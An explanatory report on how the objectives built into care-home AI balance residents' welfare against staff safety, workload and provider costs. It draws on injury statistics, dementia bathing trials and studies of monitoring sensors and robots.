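# Staff interests and staff convenience in the objectives of care AI

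## What do AI systems in care homes aim at, and whose interests do they affect?

A care home (usually called a nursing home in the US) houses people who can no longer manage on their own, with staff on hand day and night. Many residents have dementia. *Assessing technologies in dementia care* (Fu, Handels and colleagues, 2026) describes how people with dementia usually come to live in an institution. Family members care for them first, then paid helpers come to the house, and they move when their symptoms become so severe that no one can manage their care outside an institution. Care workers do most of the hands-on work in a care home. They are the nurses, aides and assistants who wash, dress, feed and lift residents. The care provider is the organisation that runs the home, employs these workers and buys the equipment.

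Care AI is software or a robot that monitors, advises on, schedules or delivers care in a care home. Its developers must decide what counts as a good result, and that decision affects staff and providers as well as residents. For example, advice on how to wash a frightened resident can protect an aide from injury, or it can only save the aide some effort or the provider a wage. In each case, the resident may end up better or worse off.

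### What care AI does in 2026

Care providers have adopted technology unevenly. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Findings from the 2025 adult social care provider technology survey* (2026), 43% of 1,085 English providers used monitoring equipment with sensors in early 2025, and 27% used no care technology. These figures are at best a rough guide to AI use in care homes, because more than half of the providers delivered care in people's own homes and the survey did not separate AI from simpler devices. The department's later guidance, *Using AI in adult social care* (2026), still describes many providers as being at an early stage, with no AI in use.

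Homes that use AI in direct care often start with monitoring. Sensors track movement, sound, heart rate or breathing and alert staff when something changes. At night, microphones that pick up unusual sounds can replace some of the room checks that wake residents.

Skilled Nursing News reported on larger schemes that two American operators described at an industry conference in autumn 2026. Signature HealthCARE runs what it calls a virtual sitter program. Software detects residents' movements, and a person in Louisville, Kentucky, watches eight to ten residents remotely, some of them in Tennessee. If a resident starts to climb out of bed, the sitter can speak to them through the device or phone the nurse on the floor. Signature has expanded the program from four facilities to 20 and reports an 80% drop in falls where it installed the system. Trilogy Health Services has fitted about 300 residents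 with a monitor worn on the chest and credits it with cutting hospitalisations by 60%. Both percentages come from the operators, who chose which buildings and residents to equip.

Other tools deal with paperwork. Burkhart's *Pflegeheim testet KI* describes a home near Munich where a nurse now speaks blood pressure readings into a tablet. She used to write them on paper and type them up when she had time during her shift. The same home spent two years trying a new device every month, including ceiling sensors that detect falls and a bed that turns its occupant automatically. Elsewhere, providers use AI to draft care plans. The Department of Health and Social Care tells them to have a staff member review every such plan, and says there is limited evidence that AI can write a truly personal one.

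Other systems advise staff on residents' behaviour. The best documented is DeCaAI, a Japanese system whose developers describe it in a leaflet from the Tokyo Center for Dementia Care Research and Practices (2023). It records a resident's pulse and body movement, the room's temperature, humidity and light, and notes that staff enter. From these it predicts behavioural and psychological symptoms of dementia, such as outbursts, repetitive acts, delusions and anxiety, 30 and 60 minutes ahead. It then sends a warning and suggested care to the care worker's phone. *Effect and Task of the Dementia Care-assist AI System* (Okonogi, Hatano and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of DeCaAI in ten group homes with 172 residents and 206 caregivers. Less Distress, a British app described in Digital Health's *App launches to prevent distressed behaviours in dementia patients*, uses events that carers log to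 suggest possible causes of agitation or withdrawal.

Some products talk to residents directly. DementiaBuddy, from a company in Nicosia, began a pilot in August 2026. Its talking companion sorts a person's words and tone into six emotional states, offers matching reminders or reassurance, and notifies carers of signs of distress or wandering. The company reports success in 967 of 1,000 test cases, which were samples of language rather than residents using the product. In Cyprus Mail's *A kinder voice* (2026), a co-founder stresses that nobody has independently verified the result. Dutch researchers are developing an agent that talks people through cooking and a robot that plays music and encourages reminiscence, though Fu and colleagues expect both to serve mainly people who still live at home.

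Care operators also use general chatbots that were not built for care homes. Priority Life Care, an operator in Indiana, uses Claude at its head office for analysis and drafting, under a rule that AI may inform care decisions but not make them, according to Senior Housing News' *'Every Vendor Now Sells AI'* (2026). Plenty of use happens without such a rule. Lacey's *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (2026) found broad agreement among English councils, suppliers and sector bodies that informal "shadow" use is already happening. Ward managers may ask a chatbot about a plan their team has already made, and Kolb's *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026) treats this habit as a risk in itself.

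### Objectives, rewards and feedback

An objective is what people build or train a system to achieve. Sometimes a person writes it down. Trilogy's chest monitor, for example, alerts the nurse when a resident's temperature stays two degrees above their own baseline for about an hour. People chose those two numbers, and the choice trades a nurse's effort against a resident's health. Raising the threshold would save the nurse some unnecessary trips but make some residents wait longer for treatment, and lowering it would do the reverse. Because the numbers are explicit, a nurse or a resident's daughter could at least read them and object.

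Other systems learn their objective from people's feedback. Training makes actions more likely when they earn a high reward, a number that measures how good an outcome was. The reward is based on feedback such as ratings, choices, corrections and incident records. *DeCaAI （でか～愛）とは* (2023), from 認知症介護研究・研修東京センター, explains that DeCaAI uses this kind of feedback. Staff enter what happened after they followed a suggestion so that the system can make better-fitting suggestions later.

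If the form that aides fill in had a single box marked "worked", with no definition of the word, one aide might tick it because a weeping resident cheered up and another because the corridor went quiet. (The real form may well be more detailed.) The system would learn to produce whatever tends to get the box ticked. Developers also train general chatbots partly on human ratings, which they convert into a reward. The trained system contains no threshold that an outsider could look up, so anyone who wants to know what it has learned to favour must test it.

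A product's stated purpose is a different thing again. A brochure may promise dignity while the software inside counts movements.

### Four interests in one sentence

Stated purposes also tend to combine several people's interests. The DeCaAI project's aim, given in its title and on the project page of the 認知症介護研究・研修センター, is to reduce the burden of care by predicting and preventing symptoms. Fukuda, Edamatsu and colleagues, in *Development of “Maji-Kami AI”*, justify another Japanese advisory service on the grounds that difficult behaviour strains staff and that homes have trouble keeping them. Trilogy's chief nursing officer wants tools that take tasks away from caregivers and improve care. Combining these interests is not dishonest, since preventing a resident's distress helps both the resident and everyone who would have had to deal with it. But the interests can conflict, and an objective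 that combines them gives no guidance when they do.

A resident's welfare covers health, comfort, freedom from fear, and some say over what other people do to their body. Staff safety is a care worker's interest in not being assaulted, injured or made ill by the work. Workload is the time and effort the work takes. A workload that stays heavy for a long time is also a safety issue, because it can lead to burnout, a lasting exhaustion that often leaves workers detached from the people they care for.

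The provider's costs are separate from all of these, although managers and vendors often mention "staff" and "efficiency" together. Owen Hammond, who runs the Idaho operator Cascadia Healthcare, calls the business a "low-margin game" in Skilled Nursing News' *'A Low-Margin Game'* (2026). Skilled Nursing News reported in October 2026 that Cascadia's plan for AI puts efficiencies before clinical uses. Providers also have regulatory interests. At one community run by Solera Senior Living, the executive director used a chatbot to help contest the findings of a state inspection, and got three of them overturned. This may have corrected three mistakes, but it is unclear whether it helped any resident or aide.

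The virtual sitter shows how one device can affect these interests differently. A resident who would have fallen gains a great deal, but one who was only reaching for a glass of water has given up some privacy to be spoken to by a worker in another state. The nurse on the floor has fewer falls to deal with but more phone calls to answer. Where the provider would otherwise have paid someone to sit by the bed, it now pays for part of a remote worker's time in Louisville.

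Lacey reports that time savings are easier to demonstrate than effects on wellbeing or staff retention. A developer who bases a system's objective on data the home already has will therefore tend to aim for saving time.

### What counts as convenience

Convenience, in the sense that matters here, is less effort for staff, gained by giving a resident less than their welfare calls for, with no serious harm averted. All the parts have to hold together. (The law has its own use for the word, chiefly in connection with restraint: any physical, chemical or other measure that limits a resident's movement or subdues their behaviour.)

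Dictated notes save staff effort and take nothing from residents, so they do not count as staff convenience. Night-time microphones are harder to classify because staff visit only when the microphones pick up a sound. This helps residents who sleep through the night because nobody opens the door, but if a resident needs turning at three in the morning and lies there silently, staff have an easier night while that resident goes without care.

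Kolb discusses sham bus stops, which some homes set up with a bench and a bus sign so that a resident who is trying to leave will sit down and wait instead. German guidance accepts such fictions only when they help a particular person and nothing more suitable is available. It rejects them when the main purpose is to relieve staff, so the same bench can be acceptable for one resident but not for another.

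A care AI can serve staff convenience without anyone intending it to. People can reasonably disagree about whether a benefit to staff is only a convenience or prevents serious harm, because overwork can make people ill. Relief from months of awkward tasks might prevent a breakdown, even if relief from any one of them only saves effort.

### A resident who hits the aide who showers her

Bathing is the personal care task that most often sets off aggression. *Effect of the Bathing Without a Battle Training Intervention* (Gozalo, Prakash and colleagues, 2014) reports that 20% to 40% of residents with dementia hit, kick, scream or show similar behaviour during a bath. Many stay upset for hours afterwards, and aides who fear injury become reluctant to bathe them.

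Suppose a resident with dementia hits the aide who showers her, and before the next wash the aide asks an advisory AI what to do. The AI can suggest showering her as usual, giving her a towel bath in bed with a second aide, or asking the doctor for a sedating drug beforehand.

One aide can give the usual shower without special arrangements. It takes less time than washing someone in bed, costs the provider nothing extra, and keeps other residents' washes on schedule. The woman gets clean in a way she may have known all her life, but she also goes through whatever made her lash out last time, perhaps the undressing or the spray, which some residents find painful. The aide, again working alone, may be hit again. If the aide starts putting off the woman's washes as a result, she will also be left dirty.

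In a towel bath, the resident stays in her own bed under blankets while an aide cleans her with warm, damp, soapy towels. The Commonwealth Fund summarises a controlled trial in which this method reduced agitation, aggression and discomfort, so both the resident and the aide stand to gain. The method is harder for aides at first. *Better Bathing for Residents With Alzheimer’s*, from I Advance Senior Care, reports that care workers learning the technique told researchers that it felt awkward and that they hurried to finish before the towels cooled. A second aide can protect the first and keep them company, and can talk to the resident or hold her hand. But the provider must then either pay for more hours or make other residents wait, and their welfare matters too. Some people with dementia might also find two aides leaning over the bed more alarming than one.

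If the drug works, the aide is safer and can manage the bath alone, so the provider needs no extra staff. The resident may be less terrified, or she may be just as terrified but no longer able to show it, and an aide in a hurry could easily mistake one for the other. Either way, she bears the medical risk. *An interpretable machine learning tool for in-home monitoring of agitation episodes* lists pneumonia, kidney injury, blood clots and stroke among the possible side effects of antipsychotics, which are commonly prescribed for agitation. The aide's gain is also uncertain, since Gozalo and colleagues describe the use of antipsychotics or physical restraint in these situations as bringing a risk of harm and little benefit. The doctor is responsible for the prescription but may never have seen the bath.

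The top suggestion on the aide's screen depends on the system's objective. If the developers reward the system whenever a bath passes without an incident report, it gets the same reward for a calm resident under warm towels as for a drugged one in the shower. If they reward short baths, the towel bath ranks below both alternatives, however the resident feels about it. To do better, the developers would need some measure of how the resident experienced the bath, and she may not be able to tell them.

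## What harm do care workers face, and does preventing it help or hurt residents?

American care workers need emergency treatment more often for overexertion than for violence. In *Nonfatal Injuries Among Skilled Nursing and Residential Care Facility Workers*, Saif, Reichard and colleagues found 7,700 injuries to staff of these facilities between 2015 and 2022 in records from a representative sample of about 67 hospital emergency departments. From these they estimated a national total of about 569,800 injuries, or 302 a year for every 10,000 full-time workers. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 223 to 382. Overexertion, which covers heavy effort, repeated movements and awkward positions, caused 116 of the 302. Violence caused 73, and falls, slips and trips caused 49.

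In a home with the equivalent of 50 full-time staff, those rates would mean about three emergency visits every two years, including one because of violence every two or three years. Violence caused 24% of the injuries, compared with 9% across all industries. Another person was the main source of half the injuries, about twice the share due to violence, presumably because that half includes injuries from lifting or turning residents. Hospitals sent 98% of the injured workers home without admitting them.

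An aide's risk is probably higher than these averages, which include cooks and office staff. The hospital records on job titles were too patchy for Saif and colleagues to separate the jobs. Workers aged 20 to 24 had the highest rate of any large age group, at 452. The overall rate fell from 369 in 2015 to 223 in 2021, possibly in part because people avoided emergency departments during the pandemic, and then rose slightly.

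Employers' records give much lower figures for violence. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026) lists 78,340 injuries and illnesses from violent acts in private industry over 2023 and 2024 combined, or 3.7 a year per 10,000 full-time workers. The count includes only cases in which the worker missed a day, changed jobs or worked under restrictions. The rate is much higher in health care. Risk & Insurance's *Health Care Assault Rates Nearly Double Over Decade* (2026) reports how the National Council on Compensation Insurance analysed the bureau's data. For every 10,000 workers in health care and social assistance, the council counted 6.4 assaults in 2011, 9.8 a year in 2021–22 and 11.9 a year in 2023–24. Nursing and residential care facilities had 34.9% of the sector's cases.

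Some of the latest rise may come from a change in method, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics adopted a new classification for 2023–24 and warns of a break in the series. Its newest release, from November 2026, describes the 2025 injury rate in nursing and residential care as essentially unchanged, but the next breakdown by cause, including violence, is not due until 2027.

Surveys of workers produce far higher numbers. *Prevalence and Risk Factors of Resident to Staff Aggression* (Yan, Lai and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 703 care workers in 70 long-term care facilities in Hong Kong. Of these workers, 97.6% reported verbal aggression from residents, 10.7% physical assault and 8.5% sexual violence. *Training Programs for Dementia Care Staff and Aggression in Nursing Homes* (Bratches, Backhouse and colleagues, 2026) used a 2024 American survey of 394 nursing home workers. When responses were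 weighted to represent the national dementia workforce, 40.8% of workers said they had experienced physical aggression from residents sometimes or often over the past year.

### Why the counts differ so much

Each method counts different events. Suppose a resident punches an aide on the arm. If the aide finishes her shift with a bruise, she may mention it in a survey, but no hospital will record it. If she has an X-ray in an emergency department and works as normal the next day, she enters the hospital figures but not the bureau's count of violence. If her own doctor treats her and she stays at home for a week, she enters the bureau's count but not the hospital figures.

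A gap remains even when only intentional injuries are compared. Of the 73 violent injuries per 10,000 workers in the emergency figures, Saif and colleagues classed 51 as intentional acts by a person. Most of the rest were injuries by a person whose intent was unclear. For 2018, the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives a rate of 21.1 intentional injuries by another person in nursing and residential care. Injuries that led to no time off work probably explain part of the difference. Under-reporting probably explains some too, since hospital staff write the emergency records without input from employers. Saif and colleagues also cite a Minnesota study in which only 5% of nursing assistants' compensation claims were for violence. But the emergency figures are also incomplete, because they leave out workers who went untreated or saw a doctor elsewhere.

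Even within one set of records, the rate of violence depends on which cases are counted. For health care in 2021–22, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Workplace Violence 2021* gives 14.2 cases per 10,000 workers, while the insurers' council gives 9.8 because it leaves out people who stayed at work on lighter or different duties. The American figures for "nursing and residential care" also combine homes for older people with homes for people who have mental illnesses, addictions or intellectual disabilities. Risk & Insurance reports a rate of 60.9 for the second group, so the combined figures probably overstate the violence in homes for older people.

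Survey wording can also change the result. The Hong Kong figure is for "physical assault" and the American one is for "hitting or other physical aggression", and a worker might well report the second but not the first. Some of the difference may still be real, since the American survey covered only people in dementia care.

The National Safety Council's *Assault at Work* describes a category of assault injuries that includes those workers suffer while trying to restrain someone who is acting violently. An injury counted as an assault therefore doesn't always mean that a resident attacked first, and holding a resident down can add to the injuries it is supposed to prevent.

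Developers who use a home's incident log to measure staff safety will miss the incidents that aides don't report. If they reward a system for fewer reports, it will get the same reward whether residents stop hitting aides or aides just stop filling in the form.

### Does harm to staff reach residents?

*Do care homes deliver person-centred care?* (Cooper, Marston and colleagues, 2018) reports an anonymous survey of 1,544 staff in 92 English care home units, conducted as part of MARQUE, a research programme on agitation. Staff were asked whether they had done or seen any of ten potentially abusive or neglectful things in the previous three months, and 51% reported that at least one happened at least sometimes.

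Physical abuse was rare. Only 14 people reported that anyone had hit or shaken a resident, and nearly all of them said it almost never happened. Neglect was common, with 26% reporting that staff made residents wait for care, 19% that residents had too little time to eat, and 11% that staff took too little care when moving someone. A quarter reported that staff avoided a resident with challenging behaviour. An aide who avoids a resident because he punched her protects herself, but she may leave him in a wet bed for the afternoon.

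The researchers also used a standard burnout questionnaire that includes a measure of depersonalisation, an unfeeling and impersonal attitude to the people in one's care. For each extra point on a home's average depersonalisation score, the odds that a worker there reported abuse or neglect were 1.19 times as high (95% interval 1.05 to 1.35). One point would raise the share of workers reporting abuse or neglect from the overall figure of 51% to about 55%. This difference is modest, but one point is also about the typical variation between homes.

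Cooper and colleagues measured burnout and abuse at a single time. A cross-sectional survey like this can show that detachment and neglect occur in the same homes, but not which came first. Detached workers may neglect residents, but workers who see neglect every day may also become detached to cope, and a bad manager could cause both. Because responses were anonymous, the researchers could not match a worker's burnout score with the same worker's answers about abuse. They compared averages between homes, so the survey does not show that the detached workers were the ones who neglected residents.

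The survey found no link between staffing ratios and reported abuse. For each additional staff member per resident, which would roughly double the staff in the average home, the odds ratio was 0.87 (interval 0.64 to 1.19). The lower end of that interval would mean a reduction of more than a third in the odds, so the survey does not rule out a large benefit from extra staff. Cooper and colleagues suggest that most homes were working at minimum legal staffing levels and added people only when very agitated residents needed one-to-one care. Staff in homes with higher ratios might then have had harder work and no more time per task. The result is therefore not good evidence for having fewer staff per shift.

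Bratches and colleagues cite earlier research linking residents' aggression to staff burnout. Cooper and colleagues expected more abuse in homes where residents had more severe behavioural symptoms, but they did not find it. Their survey could not follow individual workers and residents, so aggression may still lead to burnout and then neglect in individual cases.

Cooper and colleagues found that reports of abuse were slightly more common in homes where staff gave higher ratings to the quality of life of residents with dementia. The odds rose by a factor of 1.03 per point on the rating scale. They say this could be chance, but also suggest that burnt-out staff may notice less distress, or may think residents are doing well when care tasks finish on schedule. If so, a care AI that learned from such ratings could judge that residents are happy because their care runs on time.

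### Can one action protect both?

Residents have reasons to want less agitation too. *Carer coping and resident agitation as predictors of quality of life*, another study from the MARQUE programme, followed residents with dementia over time and linked agitation to poorer quality of life. Better care that calms a resident can therefore benefit both her and her aide. But a quiet resident may still be frightened, so it helps that several of the trials measured something besides the trouble residents caused.

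The best evidence that care workers and residents can both gain comes from a randomised trial by Sloane and colleagues (2004), which the Commonwealth Fund says took place in nine nursing homes in Oregon and six in North Carolina. The trial compared usual bathing with towel baths and with person-centred showers, which aides adapted to each resident's preferences and comfort. According to Gozalo and colleagues' summary, aggressive behaviour fell by 60% with towel baths and 53% with the adapted showers. It also fell by 7% with usual bathing, but that could easily have been chance.

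Those percentages are changes within each group. *Dementia Appendix G* (2017), from NICE, which writes health and care guidance for England, compares each new method with usual bathing. The table gives the differences, with 95% intervals in brackets. Negative numbers mean the new method did better.

| Outcome | Towel bath | Person-centred shower |
|---|---|---|
| Any aggression, per 15 minutes | −1.08 (−1.86 to −0.30) | −0.94 (−1.75 to −0.13) |
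| Attempts and grabbing, per 15 minutes | −0.97 (−1.74 to −0.20) | −0.78 (−1.54 to −0.02) |
| Hitting, biting, kicking, throwing or spitting, per 15 minutes | −0.16 (−0.48 to 0.16) | −0.33 (−0.73 to 0.07) |
| Average discomfort score | −0.56 (−0.83 to −0.29) | −0.31 (−0.54 to −0.08) |

Residents were less uncomfortable with both methods and grabbed at staff less. The confidence intervals for blows, bites and kicks include zero for both methods, so the trial does not show that either one reduced them. The trial was small, with 24 or 25 residents in each group, and could easily have missed a real reduction. The time residents spent yelling, crying or moaning did not clearly fall either. NICE rates the evidence on discomfort and overall aggression as moderate in quality and the evidence on blows as low, and notes that it had no information on dropouts. The evidence that the towel bath makes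 residents more comfortable is therefore stronger than the evidence that it protects staff, despite the method's reputation for preventing battles.

Gozalo and colleagues tested whether ordinary nursing homes could get similar results by training their own aides. Six homes in New York State took part between 2009 and 2011. Experts spent two days training a few staff from each home, who then trained the aides. Observers who did not know what the training contained watched baths before and after it, recording behaviour in 30-second intervals.

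Among the 116 residents observed in all three rounds, verbal aggression and agitation fell from 19.7% to 16.4% of bath time. Physical aggression fell from 5.1% to 3.4%, but a change of that size could have been chance (P = 0.10). These figures compare the same residents before and after, so other changes in the homes could have contributed.

The study also found that the average bath became 1.5 minutes shorter, even though aides gave more baths in bed. Bed baths fell from 14.5 to 10.3 minutes as aides became better at them, while showers took 6.7 minutes after the training. Moving a resident from the shower to a bed bath therefore still adds three or four minutes each time. The training also takes time, since the slowest home needed about two months to reach all its aides.

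Among 101 residents with complete records, the number on antipsychotic drugs fell from 29 to 20, which suggests that sedation did not cause the calmer baths. The drop does not prove that better bathing allowed doctors to stop the drugs.

### Training a whole home

Improving daily care as a whole has proved harder than improving bathing. Ballard, Corbett and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of person-centred care training and person-centred activities on quality of life*, randomly assigned 69 British nursing homes to usual care or a programme called WHELD. In each WHELD home, two staff members learned to lead the programme. They taught colleagues to understand what a distressed resident might need, planned an hour a week of activities suited to each resident, and prompted doctors to review antipsychotic prescriptions. Of 847 residents, 553 completed the nine-month trial.

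Quality of life improved by 2.54 points more than under usual care, on a scale from 31 to 124, and agitation also fell. Both effects were small, at 0.24 and 0.23 standard deviations (a measure of how much residents vary). When planning the trial, the researchers had described 0.3 as the usual minimum for a clinically meaningful benefit. Antipsychotic use was already low and did not fall. The programme cost less than usual care, so a provider could reasonably adopt it even for a small gain.

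Staff answered the questionnaires about residents' quality of life and agitation. The researchers did not let the programme's leaders answer, and they used interviewers who did not know which homes had the training. But the care workers who answered almost certainly knew, and hoping that the training had worked may have influenced their answers. Positive interactions between staff and residents, measured on a separate scale, also rose by 19.7%, which is reassuring.

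A later trial by Livingston and colleagues (2019) tested an intervention from the MARQUE programme, whose survey had linked detachment to abuse. That link gave a plausible reason to work on staff attitudes and stress. Staff attended training sessions and introduced new procedures to reduce agitation. *The value of supportive care*, a review of the cost-effectiveness of dementia care, reports that the trial followed residents for eight months and found the intervention ineffective at reducing agitation or antipsychotic use. Nor did it measurably improve residents' health-related quality of life.

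Combining the trials does not settle whether person-centered care reduces agitation. In *Effects of person-centered care at the organisational-level for people with dementia*, eight studies together showed a fall in agitation of 0.54 standard deviations, but the interval ran from a fall of 1.23 to a rise of 0.15, and results varied widely between studies. An analysis of five studies with a low risk of bias found a clear benefit, but in an analysis of five studies with consistent results, covering 1,043 participants, the effect was close to zero, at 0.05. Another review, *The Delivery of Person-Centered Care for People Living With Dementia*, reports that agitation improved in almost all studies of validated care models, but it counts how many studies found an improvement, which gives a small, weak study the same weight as a large one.

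In contrast to the MARQUE trial, the 2026 study by Bratches and colleagues found that nursing home workers who felt well prepared by their training had 0.40 times the odds of reporting frequent physical aggression (interval 0.22 to 0.71) and 0.50 times the odds for verbal aggression. In assisted living, where residents usually need less care, the odds ratios were lower, at 0.14 and 0.07.

This was another cross-sectional survey, so it cannot show that training caused such large differences. Staff reported whether they felt prepared, and an aide whom nobody has hit all year may feel prepared for that reason. Bratches and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call for intervention studies. Yan and colleagues also found that workers in Hong Kong without training reported more assaults, but the same doubt about cause applies. Homes that train their staff well may also have better managers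 or calmer residents.

The evidence supports advising an aide to try a towel bath with a resident who fights the shower. The evidence that general training will make staff safer is weaker. These studies all concern aggression, but overexertion accounts for more injuries in the emergency figures. A towel bath won't keep an aide from hurting her back when she turns a resident over. To prevent injuries like that, Saif and colleagues recommend mechanical lifts together with policies against lifting people by hand. They add that combining equipment, training and follow-up works better than any one of these alone.

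### When good care is not enough

Some conflicts will remain even in homes that do all this well. Suppose a man with dementia is calm for weeks and then punches whoever is nearest. Staff have treated his pain, changed his routine and looked for a trigger, without success. Two workers could attend every wash, but he would have less privacy and other residents would wait longer. If staff kept their distance, he would be lonelier and perhaps dirtier.

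Or a doctor could prescribe the resident a drug. Ballard and colleagues describe modest evidence that some antipsychotics, including risperidone, help with severe aggression in the short term, but the risks include death and faster cognitive decline. If the resident has already broken someone's jaw, it would be unfair to dismiss the proposal as merely convenient for staff, but the drug may still be wrong for him.

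Prediction would help less than one might hope. Suppose, for illustration, that a resident hits someone in one of every 100 washes, and that a care AI gives a warning before nine in ten of those washes but also before one in ten of the peaceful ones. About eleven of every twelve warnings would then be false. The false warnings would only take up some staff time if the response is to send a second aide to chat to him, but they would harm him if the response is to sedate him or postpone the wash.

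Sometimes the conflict comes from having too few staff on the rota. A resident's care plan calls for two people to move her, but only one aide is on the unit when she asks for the toilet at two in the morning. If the aide moves her alone, the aide may hurt her back and the resident may fall. If the aide waits for a colleague, the resident may wet herself and lie in it. An AI scheduler could recommend either option, but both put the aide or the resident at risk because of a staffing decision neither of them made.

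Saif and colleagues note that poor staffing can increase the risk of injury. The lack of a link in the English survey does not contradict this, because that survey compared overall staffing ratios with reports of abuse and could not show whether a second worker was available at a particular time, such as during the night. The provider may be able to remove the conflict between resident and aide by paying for another worker. In that case, describing the conflict as one between those two alone leaves out the party with the most power to resolve it.

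The choice is harder when a resident resists a hoist, a machine that lifts a person in a sling. Suppose a woman who can no longer stand screams and pushes the sling away when it tightens. Two aides could lift her by hand, as she would prefer, but they might injure themselves or drop her. Using the hoist against her will would frighten her and might hurt someone if she struggled in mid-air. Leaving her in bed is safest for the aides that morning, but if they do it every day, she risks pressure sores and loses the company of others in the dining room.

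If a resident refuses the hoist, that is a strong reason not to force her into the sling, especially if she understands the consequences. Her refusal does not oblige two aides to risk their backs by lifting her by hand. Before leaving her in bed, they could try a different sling, a slower lift, an aide she trusts or another time of day, though all of these take more work than leaving her there. If staff write "refused hoist" at eight o'clock and nobody comes back before lunch, they have avoided injury but also saved themselves a morning's effort. If a care AI stores only the word "refused", its records won't show whether anyone tried again.

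## When AI saves staff time, who benefits?

When staff leave a woman in bed all morning because she refused the hoist, they save time and she is worse off. Most of the time that care AI saves is harder to judge, because who benefits depends on how the time is used. Suppose bed sensors save a night aide an hour of room checks. She might spend the hour with a resident who can't sleep. She might take the break she usually misses, which protects her health if her nights are always heavy. Or the provider might decide that the night shift has time to spare and put fewer people on it.

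Even a smaller rota can help residents if the provider spends the saved wages on better pay or on keeping a struggling home open. But somebody has to check how the provider uses the savings, because a vendor's figure of "one hour saved per shift" would be the same in every case.

### Where the minutes went

*Can Technology Use Alleviate Workforce Needs in Finnish Assisted Living Services?* (Väisänen, Karhulahti-Nordström and colleagues, 2026) uses records that care workers in 55 units kept of how they spent their shifts during one week in 2024. Some units had night-time monitoring, such as motion detectors or sensor floors that alert staff when a resident moves unexpectedly. None of this equipment used AI, though AI monitors do much the same job.

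In units with monitoring, each worker gave an average of 45 more minutes of direct care per night shift (95% interval 10 to 81). But these units had fewer night workers. Going by the averages, a typical unit of 24 residents had about one night worker with monitoring and one and a half without it. The extra 45 minutes makes up for this difference only if each worker in a unit without monitoring gives 90 minutes of direct care a shift or less. If each gives two hours, residents receive a total of 165 minutes with monitoring and 180 without it. Across all shifts, staff spent about half their working time on direct care, so 90 minutes looks low even for a quiet night.

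Residents can receive less care in total without having worse nights. Staff said residents slept better without regular rounds, and some of the missing care time may have been spent on checks that only woke them up. The study was also cross-sectional, so the monitoring may not have caused either difference.

Väisänen and colleagues also found that workers spent about 10 minutes less per shift on medication where a pharmacy's machines packed each resident's doses. Direct care rose by about 5 minutes, but the interval ran from a 16-minute fall to a 26-minute rise, so residents could have received all of the saved time or none of it. Of the 89 workers who commented on the change, 48 said it gave them more time for residents and other tasks, which the time sheets neither confirm nor rule out.

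*Enhancing Quality of Resident Care and Staff Efficiency Through Implementation of Sensors* (Freeman, Otalvaro Zapata and Sargent, 2025) studied bed sensors in three homes in Canada. One manager described keeping the laptop open for alerts while folding laundry or cleaning the kitchen. Another used the sleep scores to tell doctors that the risperidone they had prescribed for sleep was not enough. Longer sleep may have been what the resident needed, but it would also have given staff an easier night, and the score would rise whether or not the resident benefited. Of the staff surveyed, 76% said the sensors made their hours more efficient, but most respondents worked at the home where the system had been introduced most successfully. The researchers did not measure residents' falls or sleep.

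### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

The most encouraging evidence comes from Japan. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024) uses surveys of nursing homes from early 2020 and 2022. 265 homes answered both, according to I Advance Senior Care's *Using Robots in Nursing Homes Correlates with Higher Employee Retention*. "Robot" is a broad term here, covering transfer robots that help staff lift and turn residents, mobility robots that help residents move about and bathe, and monitoring and communication robots, which include simple bed sensors.

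Homes that adopted more robots had lower quit rates, used restraints less and had fewer pressure ulcers (sores from lying too long in one position). Monitoring robots were most strongly linked to these improvements in care. In a brief for the Cato Institute, the three economists add that doubling the number of monitoring robots, from an average of 7.7 per home, was associated with about 1.2 more caregivers or nurses. But homes with more mobility robots had more falls.

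If the robots caused these changes, residents got some of the benefit, and homes did not simply use the saved time to cut the rota. Providers gained as well. ITIF's *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024), a summary from a technology think tank, reports a 2% rise in productivity and revenue. Workers gained unevenly. The University of Notre Dame reports that demand rose for part-time, less experienced staff and fell for experienced staff.

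The study's design provides only limited evidence that robots were the cause. Following the same homes over two years helps, but a new manager who bought sensors and discouraged restraints in the same year would produce the same pattern. The pandemic also fell between the surveys. *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by a team including three researchers who ran the original study, calls the earlier results "correlational, not necessarily causal".

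That paper also tries to estimate the robots' effect on staffing, using older data from 857 homes in 2017. Japan's prefectures planned to subsidise different numbers of robots, so a home in a generous prefecture was more likely to have one for reasons unrelated to how well it was managed. If the subsidies affected staffing only through the robots, differences in staffing linked to the subsidies can be attributed to the robots. By this method, homes with robots had about 28% more care workers and 39% more nurses. They were also 26 percentage points less likely to report difficulty keeping staff, a problem reported by about a third of all homes.

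These effects are very large. An ordinary comparison between homes with and without robots, adjusted for the same characteristics, shows about 4% more care workers, 7% more nurses and almost no difference in problems keeping staff. Eggleston and colleagues suggest that homes with the worst hiring difficulties were the most likely to buy robots, which would hide the benefit in that comparison. This is plausible, and they found no notable differences between prefectures with and without subsidies. But their method raises the estimate for care workers from 4% to 28%, so the result depends heavily on the method's assumptions.

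All the extra staff were on flexible contracts, often part-time. The survey did not record hours, so a home that replaced one full-time aide with two part-time ones would count as having added staff. The paper also has no data on restraints or pressure ulcers, so the evidence that residents benefited is still correlational.

Both studies took place in a country with a severe shortage of care workers, and all the homes in the 2017 data were non-profit. A manager who can't fill vacancies has little reason to cut jobs when sensors save staff time. The same sensors might have a different effect in a for-profit home with thin margins and plenty of applicants.

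### When monitoring adds work

Even in Japan, many care workers don't report relief from monitoring robots. Eggleston and colleagues cite a government survey in which 42% of workers who had used the robots said the technology reduced psychological burden, and 32% said it reduced visits to residents' rooms.

For *Implementing monitoring technologies in care homes for people with dementia* (2017), Hall, Brown Wilson and colleagues spent 175 hours observing three English homes in 2014. Bed sensors and pressure mats set off alarms so often that some staff avoided carrying the pagers, left dead batteries in them or said they were broken. Staff also set off many alarms themselves while caring for someone. They coped by using what they knew about residents, so if an alarm came from the room of a woman they knew was in the lounge, nobody went to look.

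One of the homes gave some residents location-tracking fobs. A resident might take hers off and walk away, sending staff to the wrong place. Another became anxious about leaving the building without her fob, so staff had to remove its batteries or give her a dud before an outing. The deputy manager concluded that using the system was more trouble than not having it. At a different home, managers installed door sensors to record night-time checks and apparently kept this from the night staff at first. The sensors served the managers' interest in supervision but did not save the aides any time.

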